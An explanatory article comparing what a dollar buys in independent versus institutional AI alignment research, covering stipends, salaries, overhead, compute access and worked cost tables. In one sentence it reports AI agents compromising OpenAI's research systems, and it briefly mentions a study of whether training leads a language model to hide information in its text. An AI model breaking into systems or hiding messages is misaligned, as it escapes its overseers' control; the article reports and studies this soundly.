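# Independent and institutional alignment research: how much a dollar buys from each

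## What is being compared when a funder chooses between a person and an organisation?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes AI alignment research in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as work on how to make AI systems that follow human intentions, do no harm along the way and remain under people's control. The work varies a great deal. In projects the institute funds, economists at Yale and MIT are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and a Stanford group is testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Some alignment research needs a lot of compute, meaning processing time and paid access to AI models, while some needs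 very little equipment of any kind.

AI companies employ many of the people who do alignment research. Outside the companies, much of the money comes from philanthropists and governments, who can pay a person to work independently or an organisation that hires researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years a major source of grants to individuals, made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution, as it reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Whether this balance between individuals and organisations is sensible depends partly on which produces more research per dollar, and that depends on what one counts.

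### The settings

The simplest arrangement is a personal grant. An independent researcher here means someone who does alignment research on such a grant, with no employer directing the work. Part of the grant is a stipend that replaces a salary, and the researcher usually pays for tax, insurance and workspace out of it.

Many grants to individuals pass through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the money, because some donors can give only for charitable purposes. According to *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, a sponsor holds the funds, provides contracts, lets the researcher draw a salary, files the returns and checks that the spending stays charitable. Ashgro, which specialises in AI safety, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue and describes independent technical researchers with grants as suitable clients. In *Apply for funding*,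 Lightcone Commons offers sponsorship to individuals whose work qualifies as charitable.

Sponsorship complicates the legal distinction between independent and institutional researchers. Under a common version, which *How to accelerate your new EA organization* calls Model A, the sponsor takes on the project's staff as its own employees or contractors and has ultimate control of the project's assets. A researcher can therefore have an employer on paper and still choose every experiment. For a comparison of research output, who directs the work matters more than who employs the researcher, so sponsored researchers who direct their own work count as independent.

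An institutional researcher draws a salary from a nonprofit, a university, a government institute or an AI company. Nonprofits range from two or three people to well-funded laboratories. FAR.AI, one of the larger ones, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. University researchers usually work in a professor's group. Ohio State's *Event Recap* mentions a $500,000 award to three of the university's faculty for AI safety research. UK AISI, a government institute, employs researchers and also gives grants to outsiders. All these employers spend money on administration, premises, management, and legal and financial services. An independent researcher does without this overhead or pays for it personally.

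People in the field often use "independent" for anyone outside the AI companies. The $7.5 million that OpenAI announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* went to a UK AISI fund whose grantees include Stanford professors. FAR.AI, which has tens of millions of dollars, calls itself an independent institution. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) grouped independent researchers with academics and participants in training programmes in an "Other" category, estimated at about 80 people, so its figure can't be used to count independents in the narrow sense.

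Even the narrow sense covers several ways of working. Some grantees work alone, and others form informal teams in which no member employs another. The Foresight Institute offers grants, office space and compute together at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and it prefers applicants who will be there in person. Participants in fellowships such as MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp work under an experienced researcher for a limited period. Garg (2026) catalogued these fellowships' projects and mentor streams in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

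The comparison is between a self-directed grantee, working alone or in an informal team, and a salaried researcher. Mentored fellows fall between the two because they have supervision but no job. Evidence about them bears on what supervision is worth, but citing a fellowship's successes in favour of either independent research or organisations claims more than the evidence supports.

### Who pays

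Most of the large funders give mainly to organisations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a picture of their size and habits:

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, draws most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and now also Moskovitz, recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, in 115 grants to 114 organisations.
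- Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across AI and its other causes, and finds most of its grantees itself.
- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes no unsolicited requests.
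- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has said it is finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" but has no application route for safety work.

Among public funders, UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million to about 60 projects, at up to £1 million each. The money comes from government, companies and charities. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

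Individuals have fewer funders to apply to than organisations do, and the grants are smaller. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, the successor to LTFF, typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000 to individuals and new projects. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, an average of about $7,200 each. Manifund runs a platform where applicants post proposals publicly and donors fund them directly. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has €50 million to spend over three to seven years on individuals and young organisations. Lightcone Commons, where several funders share evaluators, expects to distribute about $45 million to individuals, nonprofits and companies in its first round.

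These lists overlap more than they seem to, because a donation to an organisation may end up paying a person's stipend. Coefficient Giving has given BlueDot $25.6 million in general support, and FAR.AI used a $12 million grant from the same funder to support academics and independent researchers, according to *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*.

AI companies mostly pay their alignment staff out of revenue, and donors have no ordinary way to add to that payroll, so a funder is usually choosing between individuals and nonprofits or universities. Companies still matter to the comparison because a grantee might otherwise work at one. Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially company staff, could have more impact by starting their own projects. If a company employee leaves to do so, the research they would have done at the company is part of the comparison.

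### Cost-effectiveness

The usual way to put the comparison is as a ratio:

cost-effectiveness = (expected value of research with the grant − expected value of research without it) ÷ full cost

Full cost is everything spent to obtain the research: pay, benefits, overhead, compute and the funder's own costs of choosing whom to support. "Expected" means weighted by probability, and the weighting matters a lot for early-stage research. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* predicts that most of the new fund's grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional great success will make up for the rest. A funder who looks back over ten grants and finds no great success has therefore learned little about their expected value.

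The amount to subtract is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the grant, and it is seldom zero. The same post notes that applicants who cannot get money in time may do a PhD or take a secure job, and a PhD student can do alignment research too. At the other extreme, a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens at all. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 for finished research, much of it on building AI systems that accept correction. A prize cannot change work that already exists, so by this measure all its value comes from the later research it encourages, which is what Harms hopes for.

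In this invented example, a funder can support one independent researcher for a year or pay for one more researcher at a nonprofit. The "points" are an arbitrary measure of research value.

| | Independent researcher | Extra nonprofit researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with the grant | 10 points | 18 points |
| Expected value without it | 4 points | 4 points |
| Full cost | $100,000 | $200,000 |
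| Gain per $100,000 | 6 points | 7 points |

If the funder had not subtracted the work that would have happened without the grant, the independent would have led the nonprofit by 10 points per $100,000 to 9. The subtraction reverses the order because this independent would have done a good part of the work anyway, on savings or at weekends, while the nonprofit had only a modest chance of finding the money for the post elsewhere.

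Funders do not often write out such calculations. In a discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one LTFF manager guessed that the fund's managers made explicit back-of-the-envelope estimates for 5% to 20% of grants, though some estimates covered a whole class of grants, such as those to independent researchers. Most decisions rest on judgement about the same quantities. The lead in the example is small, and each of three further choices about what to count can reverse it.

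### Average and marginal effects

The effect of the marginal dollar, the next one a recipient gets, can differ greatly from the average effect of the money it has already received. Suppose the nonprofit's 18 points describe its existing staff, who already have the best projects. The next hire takes on a project the others passed over, and the gain from the grant is 10 points instead of 14. The nonprofit's rate drops to 5 points per $100,000, which puts the independent ahead. The marginal dollar can also favour the nonprofit. If the office and the managers are already in place, the extra researcher might cost $150,000, and a 14-point gain then works out to more than 9 points per $100,000.

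UK AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the project's £27 million and said its money increased the number of already-vetted projects the round could support. If UK AISI funded proposals in order of merit, OpenAI's money paid for the ones nearest the cut-off, which were presumably weaker than the average funded project. It also added very little selection cost, because the reviewing was happening anyway.

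At a large nonprofit, the next dollar may not pay for another researcher. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget more for compute and higher salaries. Either may be worthwhile, but dividing the budget by head count will not show what the extra spending achieved.

### Cost to the funder and cost to everyone

Full cost includes money from other contributors. A funder who divides the gain by only its own grant gets a higher figure and may rank the candidates differently. If an AI company donates $40,000 of the independent's $100,000 cost as model access, the funder pays $60,000 for a 6-point gain, or 10 points per $100,000 of its own money. It then prefers the independent to the nonprofit, which gains 7 points per $100,000. When everyone's spending is counted, the independent gains only 6 points per $100,000, and the nonprofit ranks first.

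Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, makes such gifts, offering up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers also contribute when they accept a stipend below what an employer would pay them. Other donors contribute too, which according to Lightcone Commons gives each funder a reason to pay last, because if others go first it has more left for the things only it cares about. To counter this, the platform splits a shared project's cost in proportion to what each funder is giving in that round.

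The right denominator depends on where the other money would have gone. Credits that would otherwise have expired cost the field almost nothing. But a funder who cares about the total amount of good research should count in full any credits, or a second donor's dollars, that would otherwise have supported an equally good project.

### Research now and researchers later

A grant can produce findings this year and also help the recipient become a better researcher. Many grants to individuals aim to develop the researcher. BlueDot gives up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and EA Funds lists training among the things it supports. In the earlier example, if the grant raises the independent researcher's chance of a productive later career from 10% to 30%, and such a career is worth 20 points, that adds 4 expected points. The independent's total is then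 10 points per $100,000, compared with 7 for the nonprofit. This assumes the nonprofit's recruit is an established researcher whose career the grant does not change.

The value of those 4 points depends on when research matters most. Coefficient Giving's AI team plans partly for the possibility that AI will transform the world within the next few years. If that happens, work that arrives in 2032 may come too late to help. In the example, the nonprofit is ahead again if a point of later research is worth less than a quarter of a point of research today.

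Like personal grants, jobs at nonprofits and universities provide training, and an organisation can keep hiring after its first grant runs out. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that organisations are now the scarce resource, because the field has built many programmes for developing researchers and far fewer for starting the organisations that would employ them. If that is right, the value of a trained independent researcher depends partly on whether anyone has founded an organisation where that person can work next.

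## What does a year of research cost in each setting?

A year of independent research costs the stipend plus a few smaller items, so the total depends largely on how funders set stipends. As a rule of thumb, LTFF offered about 70% of what the applicant could earn for similar industry work in the place where they planned to do the research. The fund relied on this rule most for new grantees with no track record.

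Applicants to LTFF first named a figure. The fund manager handling the application then estimated the industry salary, took 70% of it and compared the result with the request. If the two were close, LTFF paid what the applicant had asked for. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount based on things like the applicant's track record. Managers were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so an applicant who asked for half the going rate could easily receive only that. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the figure.

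One guest manager described exceptions to the rule for high and low earners. The fund would probably not pay 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, but if someone's alternative paid $50,000, it could be reasonable to match that in full or even exceed it. The fund also considered living costs, family circumstances and the quality of the research.

The fund's managers wanted to pay enough that good researchers would not simply stay in industry, but little enough to deter people who mainly wanted an income without a boss. They believed some grantees could have earned more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. A reader asked why the fund didn't use academic pay as its benchmark, since so many grantees did academic-style work. The reply was that professors also get prestige and tenure, whereas a grant provides only money.

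### Labour the researcher donates

A 70% stipend amounts to more than a 30% pay cut, because LTFF provided no health insurance, office or operations support. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought self-employed people should generally get 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll tax, administration and similar costs.

Suppose a researcher who could earn $200,000 in industry takes a $140,000 stipend instead. By Habryka's estimate, that stipend is worth the same as a salary of $100,000 to $117,000, so the researcher is in effect donating $83,000 to $100,000 of labour a year, which doesn't appear in any budget. If the fund had added Habryka's 20% to 40% on top of the 70%, the stipend would have been 84% to 98% of the industry salary, and the saving would have fallen from 30% to between 2% and 16%.

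The donated labour, like donated model credits, is a cost to the field only if the money would otherwise have gone to alignment research. The field loses the researcher's extra pay if they would have given it to another alignment project, but not if they would have spent it on a bigger flat. The industry salary is also only an estimate of what the researcher could earn, so the formula overstates the donation of someone who couldn't have got the industry job.

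Not every researcher can make a donation of this size, or keep making one. It is easier for people with savings and no children, so a funder who relies on it will tend to attract those people.

### What LTFF paid

LTFF's grants from January 2022 to April 2023 show how much stipends varied. The fund generally expected grantees to work full time, so converting each grant to an annual rate gives a fair comparison.

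| Work funded | Period | Grant | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research on the theory of agents, and starting a group in Buenos Aires | 6 months | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Research and training on AI systems that accept correction | 18 months | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Formal approaches to alignment | 6 months | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Alignment research | 12 months | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Interpreting the internal workings of a small trained agent | 6 months | $50,000 | $100,000 |
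| Making language models useful for alignment research | 12 months | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Theory of how AI systems form abstractions | 12 months | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| How training shapes an AI system's values, and interpretability | 12 months | $220,000 | $220,000 |

About 35 of the fund's grants in this period each supported one named person for at least six months of alignment research or training, excluding part-time work and doctoral support. The median rate was about $60,000 a year. All the alignment organisations discussed below pay much more, but many of these grantees were still learning the field, and many lived outside the United States.

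Some of the rates are misleading on their own. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, received $100,000 for two years, but that grant covered only half of Kosoy's stipend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, paid the other half. Another grant, of $150,000 for one year, included travel and equipment. Team grants also have to be divided among the members. Four people shared $167,480 for six months, which is about $84,000 each at an annual rate.

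Experienced independents were expensive. The $220,000 grant went to Alexander Turner, whom the fund had already supported several times, including with a $31,500 supplement to a university fellowship in 2022. By 2023 Turner had a track record, and the fund approved a full year's stipend at a rate comparable to a good nonprofit salary. Setting the $60,000 median against a senior nonprofit researcher's pay would therefore compare levels of experience as much as ways of employing researchers.

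Short grants also leave gaps in income. If a researcher waits a month without pay after every six months of funding, six months' pay has to cover seven months, so a rate of $100,000 a year becomes about $86,000. LTFF's median response time was 29 days, close to the one-month gap in this example. In mid-2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard, because it was unsure how much money it would have. These delays add nothing to the funder's costs, but the researcher loses income and may lose working time.

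### Stipends in 2026

Pay in the field has risen a lot since the grants above were made. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which announced LTFF's successor, gives no formula for stipends. Fellowships publish their rates, so they are the best guide to what early-career researchers now receive.

MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month for its autumn 2026 programme and offers $6,400 for the one starting in January 2027, an increase of 28%. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the new rate as $1,600 a week, which would come to $83,200 over a full year. Fellows also get housing, an office, travel, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. If housing and a desk in Berkeley cost $3,000 a month, an independent researcher would need about $119,000 a year to be as well off, before counting the meals.

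MATS fellows can apply for a six- or twelve-month extension, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one. The extension resembles a personal grant in some ways. MATS arranges a stipend, housing and compute. Fellows are responsible for their own progress and, depending on where they live, may owe tax on the money.

Anthropic pays its fellows much more. They spend four months on a safety project with a mentor from the company and receive $3,850 a week in the United States, or about $200,000 at an annual rate. They also get benefits, a workspace and a compute budget. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports the same rate for the cohort starting in autumn 2026. Anthropic uses the programme partly to find staff, and more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, so it has a reason to pay more than a charity would.

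These places include mentorship, but their rates still matter to funders of independent researchers because a promising applicant can now compare a personal grant with $83,000 plus housing, or with $200,000.

### Salaries

Pay differs almost as much among alignment nonprofits as it does between them and AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, advertised $140,000 to $200,000 in its *Research Engineer/Scientist* listing. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* listing offered $120,000 to $190,000, depending on experience and location. MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher* listing, for a post closer to policy than to alignment, offered $120,000 to $200,000.

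METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, offered $286,000 to $503,000 for both its evaluation role (*Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*) and its general research role (*Member of Technical Staff*). The midpoint of that range is more than twice the midpoint at either FAR.AI or the Center for AI Safety. METR's range for investigators of security incidents at AI companies goes up to about $579,000 (*Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*).

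METR's pay has also risen quickly. In late 2023, METR offered researchers $158,000 to $276,000. Earlier in 2026 the range was $250,000 to $450,000, with more available for exceptional people, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The current range is about 80% higher than in 2023. A cost comparison that uses salaries from three years ago will make this kind of organisation look far cheaper than it is.

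Competition from AI companies probably explains much of the increase. OpenAI advertises $295,000 to $445,000 in *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and $250,000 to $445,000 in *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), both plus equity. An older Anthropic advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, lists $315,000 to $340,000. *Research Scientist Frontier Red Team Emerging Risks*, apparently also an Anthropic post, lists $350,000 to $850,000. These figures exclude equity, which at a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary.

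Advertised salary ranges are only a rough guide to what organisations spend, because they don't show where most employees fall within the range. They are more useful to a funder considering one more hire, who needs to know what a nonprofit thinks it must offer to attract applicants.

University pay is harder to compare because a grant rarely covers all of it. Two people who looked up computer science faculty salaries at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 found one professor earning more than $300,000 and another, apparently in a second year as an assistant professor, earning about $150,000. The university already pays its faculty to teach and do research, so a funder can get some of a professor's time by paying for summer salary, a student or a break from teaching. LTFF gave $64,000 to a doctoral student to teach less and work on a theoretical alignment problem. With a grant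 like this, the funder gets research from someone who already has training, an office and a supervisor through the university.

### Overhead, item by item

Some of what an employer spends on top of salary falls on an independent researcher too, and some of it disappears.

In the United States, the employer and the employee each pay payroll tax of 7.65% on most salaries, and a self-employed researcher pays both halves. Independent research therefore saves nothing on payroll tax, although the employer's half isn't a separate item in the funder's budget because the grantee pays it out of the stipend.

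The Center for AI Safety provides health insurance for its employees and their dependants and adds up to 4% of salary to their pension savings, which is at most $5,600 to $8,000 a year across its advertised salary range. METR pays for therapy, training and home-office equipment and gives new parents 21 weeks of leave. Independent researchers have to buy their own health insurance and save for retirement without an employer's contribution. They usually get no paid parental leave, because no employer pays them while they are off work.

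In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), a public question-and-answer session with the fund's managers, one participant had compared the grants needed to provide the same take-home pay through self-employment and through an institution. Self-employment needed the smaller grant, even before counting the institution's overhead, because the taxes on self-employment and employment came to similar amounts and the self-employed could claim an extra US tax deduction. The participant warned that the result might not hold at other incomes or in other countries.

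This is compatible with Habryka's view that the self-employed need 20% to 40% more. A stipend has to be larger than a salary to leave the researcher equally well off, but it can be larger without necessarily exceeding the employer's total cost, which includes the salary, tax and insurance.

Many independent researchers work without an office. A theorist may be happy at home, while someone running experiments with colleagues may want a desk near them. Some independents rent places in shared offices like FAR.AI's 40-person workspace in Berkeley.

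The two settings differ most in administration and management. A nonprofit needs someone to run payroll, keep accounts, arrange visas, hire people and oversee the research. A grantee does a little of this work and skips the rest. Researchers can buy this kind of help separately. In 2022, LTFF paid $84,000 for a year of executive and research assistance shared between two researchers, or $42,000 each. Few individual grants include anything similar.

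A fiscal sponsor takes over some of this administration. Ashgro usually charges 5% to 10%, or $7,500 to $15,000 on a $150,000 grant. According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, an independent researcher needs fiscal sponsorship to receive money from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. Virtual research institutes are another option. Participants in the Long-Term Future Fund session said some of these institutes administer academic grants for much lower overheads than a traditional university and can formally employ the researcher, which may help with health cover.

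Funding platforms also charge fees. Lightcone Commons takes 3% for the platform and 2% for its evaluators, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A fee like this adds the same percentage to a grant whether it goes to a person or an organisation, so it doesn't change which is cheaper.

Universities recover overhead through an indirect-cost rate, a percentage they add to a project's direct costs to pay for buildings, libraries and administration. The funder of a project with $100,000 in direct costs pays $115,000 at a 15% rate and $155,000 at a 55% rate. Large American research universities often negotiate rates above 50% with the federal government, while private funders commonly cap the rate at 10% or 15%. A cap doesn't reduce the university's overhead, so the university covers the difference from its other income or moves some of the costs into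 the project's direct budget.

Dividing an organisation's income by its staff can give a badly wrong estimate of what a researcher-year costs. FAR.AI's 2025 commitments of more than $30 million, divided by a staff of just over 30, come to about $1 million per person. But commitments can cover several years, some of the staff don't do research, and FAR.AI also runs events and a workspace and gives grants to researchers elsewhere. A funder who wants the real figure has to ask for one year's research spending and the number of full-time researchers it paid for.

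### One researcher in three settings

Adding up the cost line by line avoids the problem. The example here is a researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area who could earn $200,000 in industry. As a grantee, the researcher gets 70% of that, or $140,000. A nonprofit offers $160,000, which is within the salary ranges at both FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. A university offers a postdoc, a temporary research post for people with doctorates, at an assumed $75,000. All three budgets exclude compute.

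| | Independent grantee | Nonprofit employee | University postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend or salary | $140,000 | $160,000 | $75,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | grantee pays | $12,240 | $5,740 |
| Health insurance | grantee pays | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Pension contribution | none | $6,400 | none |
| Office and meals | grantee pays | $20,000 | in indirect costs |
| Equipment and travel | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
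| Management and administration | none | $50,000 | in indirect costs |
| Fiscal sponsor, 7.5% of the grant | $11,760 | none | none |
| University indirect costs, 15% | none | none | $15,110 |
| **Cost to the funder** | **$156,760** | **$268,640** | **$115,850** |

The pension line uses the Center for AI Safety's 4%, and the sponsor's fee is the middle of Ashgro's range. The figures for insurance, offices, equipment and management are assumptions. The management figure is based on one manager or administrator for every four researchers, with each manager or administrator costing $200,000 a year in total.

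On these figures, a year of research costs 1.7 times as much at the nonprofit as on the grant, so the researcher would have to be 1.7 times as productive at the nonprofit to give the same value per dollar. The postdoc costs the least, and the grantee would have to be about 1.35 times as productive as the postdoc to give the same value per dollar.

The grantee costs less largely because they accept lower pay and cover expenses an employer would normally pay. After about $9,900 for the employer's half of payroll tax, $15,000 for insurance and perhaps $6,000 for a desk, the $140,000 stipend is worth roughly a $109,000 salary, compared with the $160,000 the nonprofit pays.

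To leave the grantee as well off as the nonprofit's employee, the funder would have to pay a stipend of about $200,000, enough to cover the $160,000 salary, payroll tax, insurance, pension contribution and a desk. Equipment and the sponsor's fee bring the grant to about $221,000. The nonprofit then costs 1.2 times as much as the grant, which removes more than half of the original gap.

The $50,000 for management and administration accounts for the remaining gap. Without it, the nonprofit would cost $218,640, slightly less than the equal-pay grant. To justify the nonprofit's higher cost, management has to raise a researcher's output by about a fifth if the funder pays people the same in both settings, or by about 70% if the funder pays independents less.

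Management is also the cost that varies most between organisations. A small nonprofit with one manager for every two researchers spends $100,000 per researcher on management, which raises the total to about $319,000, twice the cost of the original grant. If one manager can support eight researchers, the total falls to about $244,000.

The postdoc's low cost depends on the low salary and the cap on indirect costs. If the university charged 55% instead of 15%, the total would be about $156,000, almost the same as the grant. The postdoc also gives up $125,000 a year in pay compared with industry, more than anyone else in the table. Some people accept that because they want an academic career, but a researcher who doesn't want one is unlikely to take the job.

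None of these totals fits an organisation that pays as much as METR, where a researcher on $400,000 would cost more than $500,000 a year under the same overhead assumptions. The 70% rule, applied strictly, would give someone who could earn $400,000 elsewhere a stipend of $280,000. But LTFF's largest one-year stipend in 2022 and early 2023 was $220,000, and its managers were reluctant to apply the rule at high salaries. The break-even ratio is therefore higher for the most sought-after researchers, but only if they would accept the grant, and many would not.

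### A cheaper place to live

Location changes these figures more than any overhead item does. LTFF tied stipends to local industry pay, so it could support people in some countries for a small fraction of the Bay Area price. The grant that included starting a group in Buenos Aires cost $12,000 a year, so the $220,000 stipend would have paid for 18 such grants.

Organisations can make some of the same savings. FAR.AI hires in most countries and adjusts pay for location. Outside the United States it uses an employer of record, a local company that formally employs staff on its behalf. Anthropic pays its fellows £2,310 a week in Britain and C$4,300 in Canada, roughly a fifth less than the American stipend at early 2026 exchange rates. METR and the Center for AI Safety, by contrast, advertise mostly in-office roles in Berkeley or San Francisco.

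If a researcher lives in a city where comparable industry jobs pay $50,000 and the funder matches that in full, the grant comes to about $59,500, including the sponsor's fee and $5,000 for equipment. A Bay Area nonprofit that hires the same person remotely at $50,000 might add 20% for local taxes, insurance and the employer of record. With $5,000 for equipment and the same $50,000 for management, its total is $115,000. Both options are much cheaper than before, but the nonprofit now costs 1.9 times as much as the grant instead of 1.7 times, because its managers still live in California and its management costs have not fallen.

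If the nonprofit pays the bottom of FAR.AI's range, $120,000, its total is $199,000, or 3.3 times the cost of the grant. An organisation based entirely in the cheaper city could employ the researcher for about $85,000, or 1.4 times the cost of the grant, including $15,000 per researcher for local management and $5,000 for an office.

People in the field disagree about how much talent is available at these prices. One person trying to recruit researchers in Eastern Europe said in 2023 that $150,000 a year would pay three top professors there to work on alignment full time, and that they would be happy with it. Another person in the discussion replied that researchers compare an offer with their other offers rather than with the local cost of living. They gave the example of the Dallas area, where housing costs a third to a fifth as much as in the Bay Area but a skilled engineer can still find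 work for more than $150,000.

Both could be right about the places they had in mind. Dallas employers compete with the rest of the United States for engineers, so cheap housing does little to lower the stipend a good researcher will accept. In much of Eastern Europe, as the recruiter noted, high-paid work is scarce and local wages are low, so a modest stipend could attract capable people. That saving lasts only while the local job market stays separate. Once remote employers start offering the same people $120,000, a $50,000 grant has to compete with that salary.

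## How does access to compute and models change the comparison?

The budgets above leave out compute. A theorist can manage with very little, but for someone who wants to change how a company trains a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), compute can cost more than the rest of the budget. A grantee may also be unable to buy the necessary access at any price.

### From theory to frontier training

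For theoretical research, the earlier cost comparison needs no adjustment for compute. A theory project can spend nearly all of its money on people, so an employer with a lot of compute has little extra to offer a theorist. In January 2024, LTFF gave John Wentworth a $200,000 stipend for a year's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to sort the world into the same concepts. The fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues) lists no separate sum for compute. The Alignment Project, whose grants start at £50,000, supports a current example by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. Part of their project concerns "memory design". Developers can build AI systems that remember things or deliberately forget them, and UK AISI says this may offer new ways to shape behaviour.

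Experiments on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a compute budget. Researchers usually rent GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, by the hour. LTFF gave Yuxiao Li a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for compute to do interpretability research, so compute made up 22% of the grant. Thinking Machines Lab's credits go up to $50,000, five times Li's compute budget. The Stanford project on more predictable training, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, probably needs more compute than Li's, because they plan to test their method at a meaningful scale.

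Training experiments on frontier models cost much more. A run that occupies 1,000 GPUs for two weeks would cost about $1 million at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, which is three-quarters of the largest grant the Alignment Project offers. An outsider with $1 million would still need access to the model. In July 2026, after AI agents compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a training service and restored it with new restrictions. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that until 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements. Neither a grantee nor a nonprofit could have run those tests alone, because they involved training OpenAI's models on its own systems.

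Money and access are separate obstacles. Anyone can pay to send prompts to a released model and study the answers. Researchers can also inspect the internals of an open-weight model and retrain it. But they usually need a job at the company developing a closed frontier model, or an agreement with it, to study that model partway through training.

OpenAI similarly argues that AI companies are in a unique position to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. It also sees outside research as insurance. If a breakthrough in AI makes today's alignment methods obsolete, foundational work based on different assumptions could turn out to matter most. This is a company's opinion about its own role, and it includes no figures on what either kind of research achieves,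 though the point about access is hard to dispute.

Neither an independent researcher nor a nonprofit with 30 staff can retrain OpenAI's newest model, so access to compute and models separates the two less than a funder might expect. The nonprofit can still pay for larger experiments on open-weight models, and it may find it easier than an individual would to negotiate special access with a company.

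### What small compute grants have bought

LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent GPUs for a study of how well instruction-following generalises. At an assumed $2 an hour, that pays for one GPU running continuously for about a month. It was Clymer's first technical project in AI safety.

The study concerned reward models, which score another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. People can check answers to easy tasks, but they will increasingly need AI systems to do tasks they can't check. Clymer imitated this problem with a method called sandwiching. A non-expert who can't judge the model's performance on the harder material provides the training data, and an expert then evaluates the results. If a reward model had learned to score how well an answer follows instructions, it should have done so on the hard tasks too.

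Training on easy tasks failed to carry over to hard ones, even where the researchers were fairly confident that the model knew enough to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that the reward models favoured answers in the style of personas that resemble internet text. This negative result was useful because Clymer had thought that training models on general instruction-following might be a plausible approach to alignment. The project also published a benchmark that other people can use.

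The $1,500 grant paid for none of Clymer's time. If the work took three months and that time was worth LTFF's median stipend of about $60,000 a year, the total cost was $16,500, or 11 times the grant. That is still cheap for a paper and a benchmark. But a funder can't expect to buy many such papers for $1,500 each, because they depend on people who already have another income.

Other compute grants were of similar size. Felix Binder received $2,000 to test whether ordinary, well-intentioned training could lead a language model to hide information in its text. Scott Viteri received $10,000 for a year of compute to develop a training technique that rewards prosocial behaviour. He hoped a strong demonstration would persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to use the technique in its next large training run. If a plan like this works, the funder only has to pay for a cheap test, because the company pays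 for the expensive one. Zhang and colleagues describe results only for a selection of grants they found interesting, including Clymer's, so his success is weak evidence of how often small compute grants succeed.

Work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into parts a person may be able to interpret, allows a rare comparison of the two settings on nearly the same idea. In October 2023 LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 and Hoagy Cunningham about $36,000 for research on them, and Anthropic published similar research at around the same time. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought the work from both sources was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety that year. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building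 on the method, which the independents' results did not.

Zhang found the objection plausible but didn't feel qualified to judge it. If the critic was right, the independents came up with a good idea for very little money, and Anthropic used its resources to produce the evidence that made the idea convincing. Those resources included more staff and a larger audience as well as compute, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

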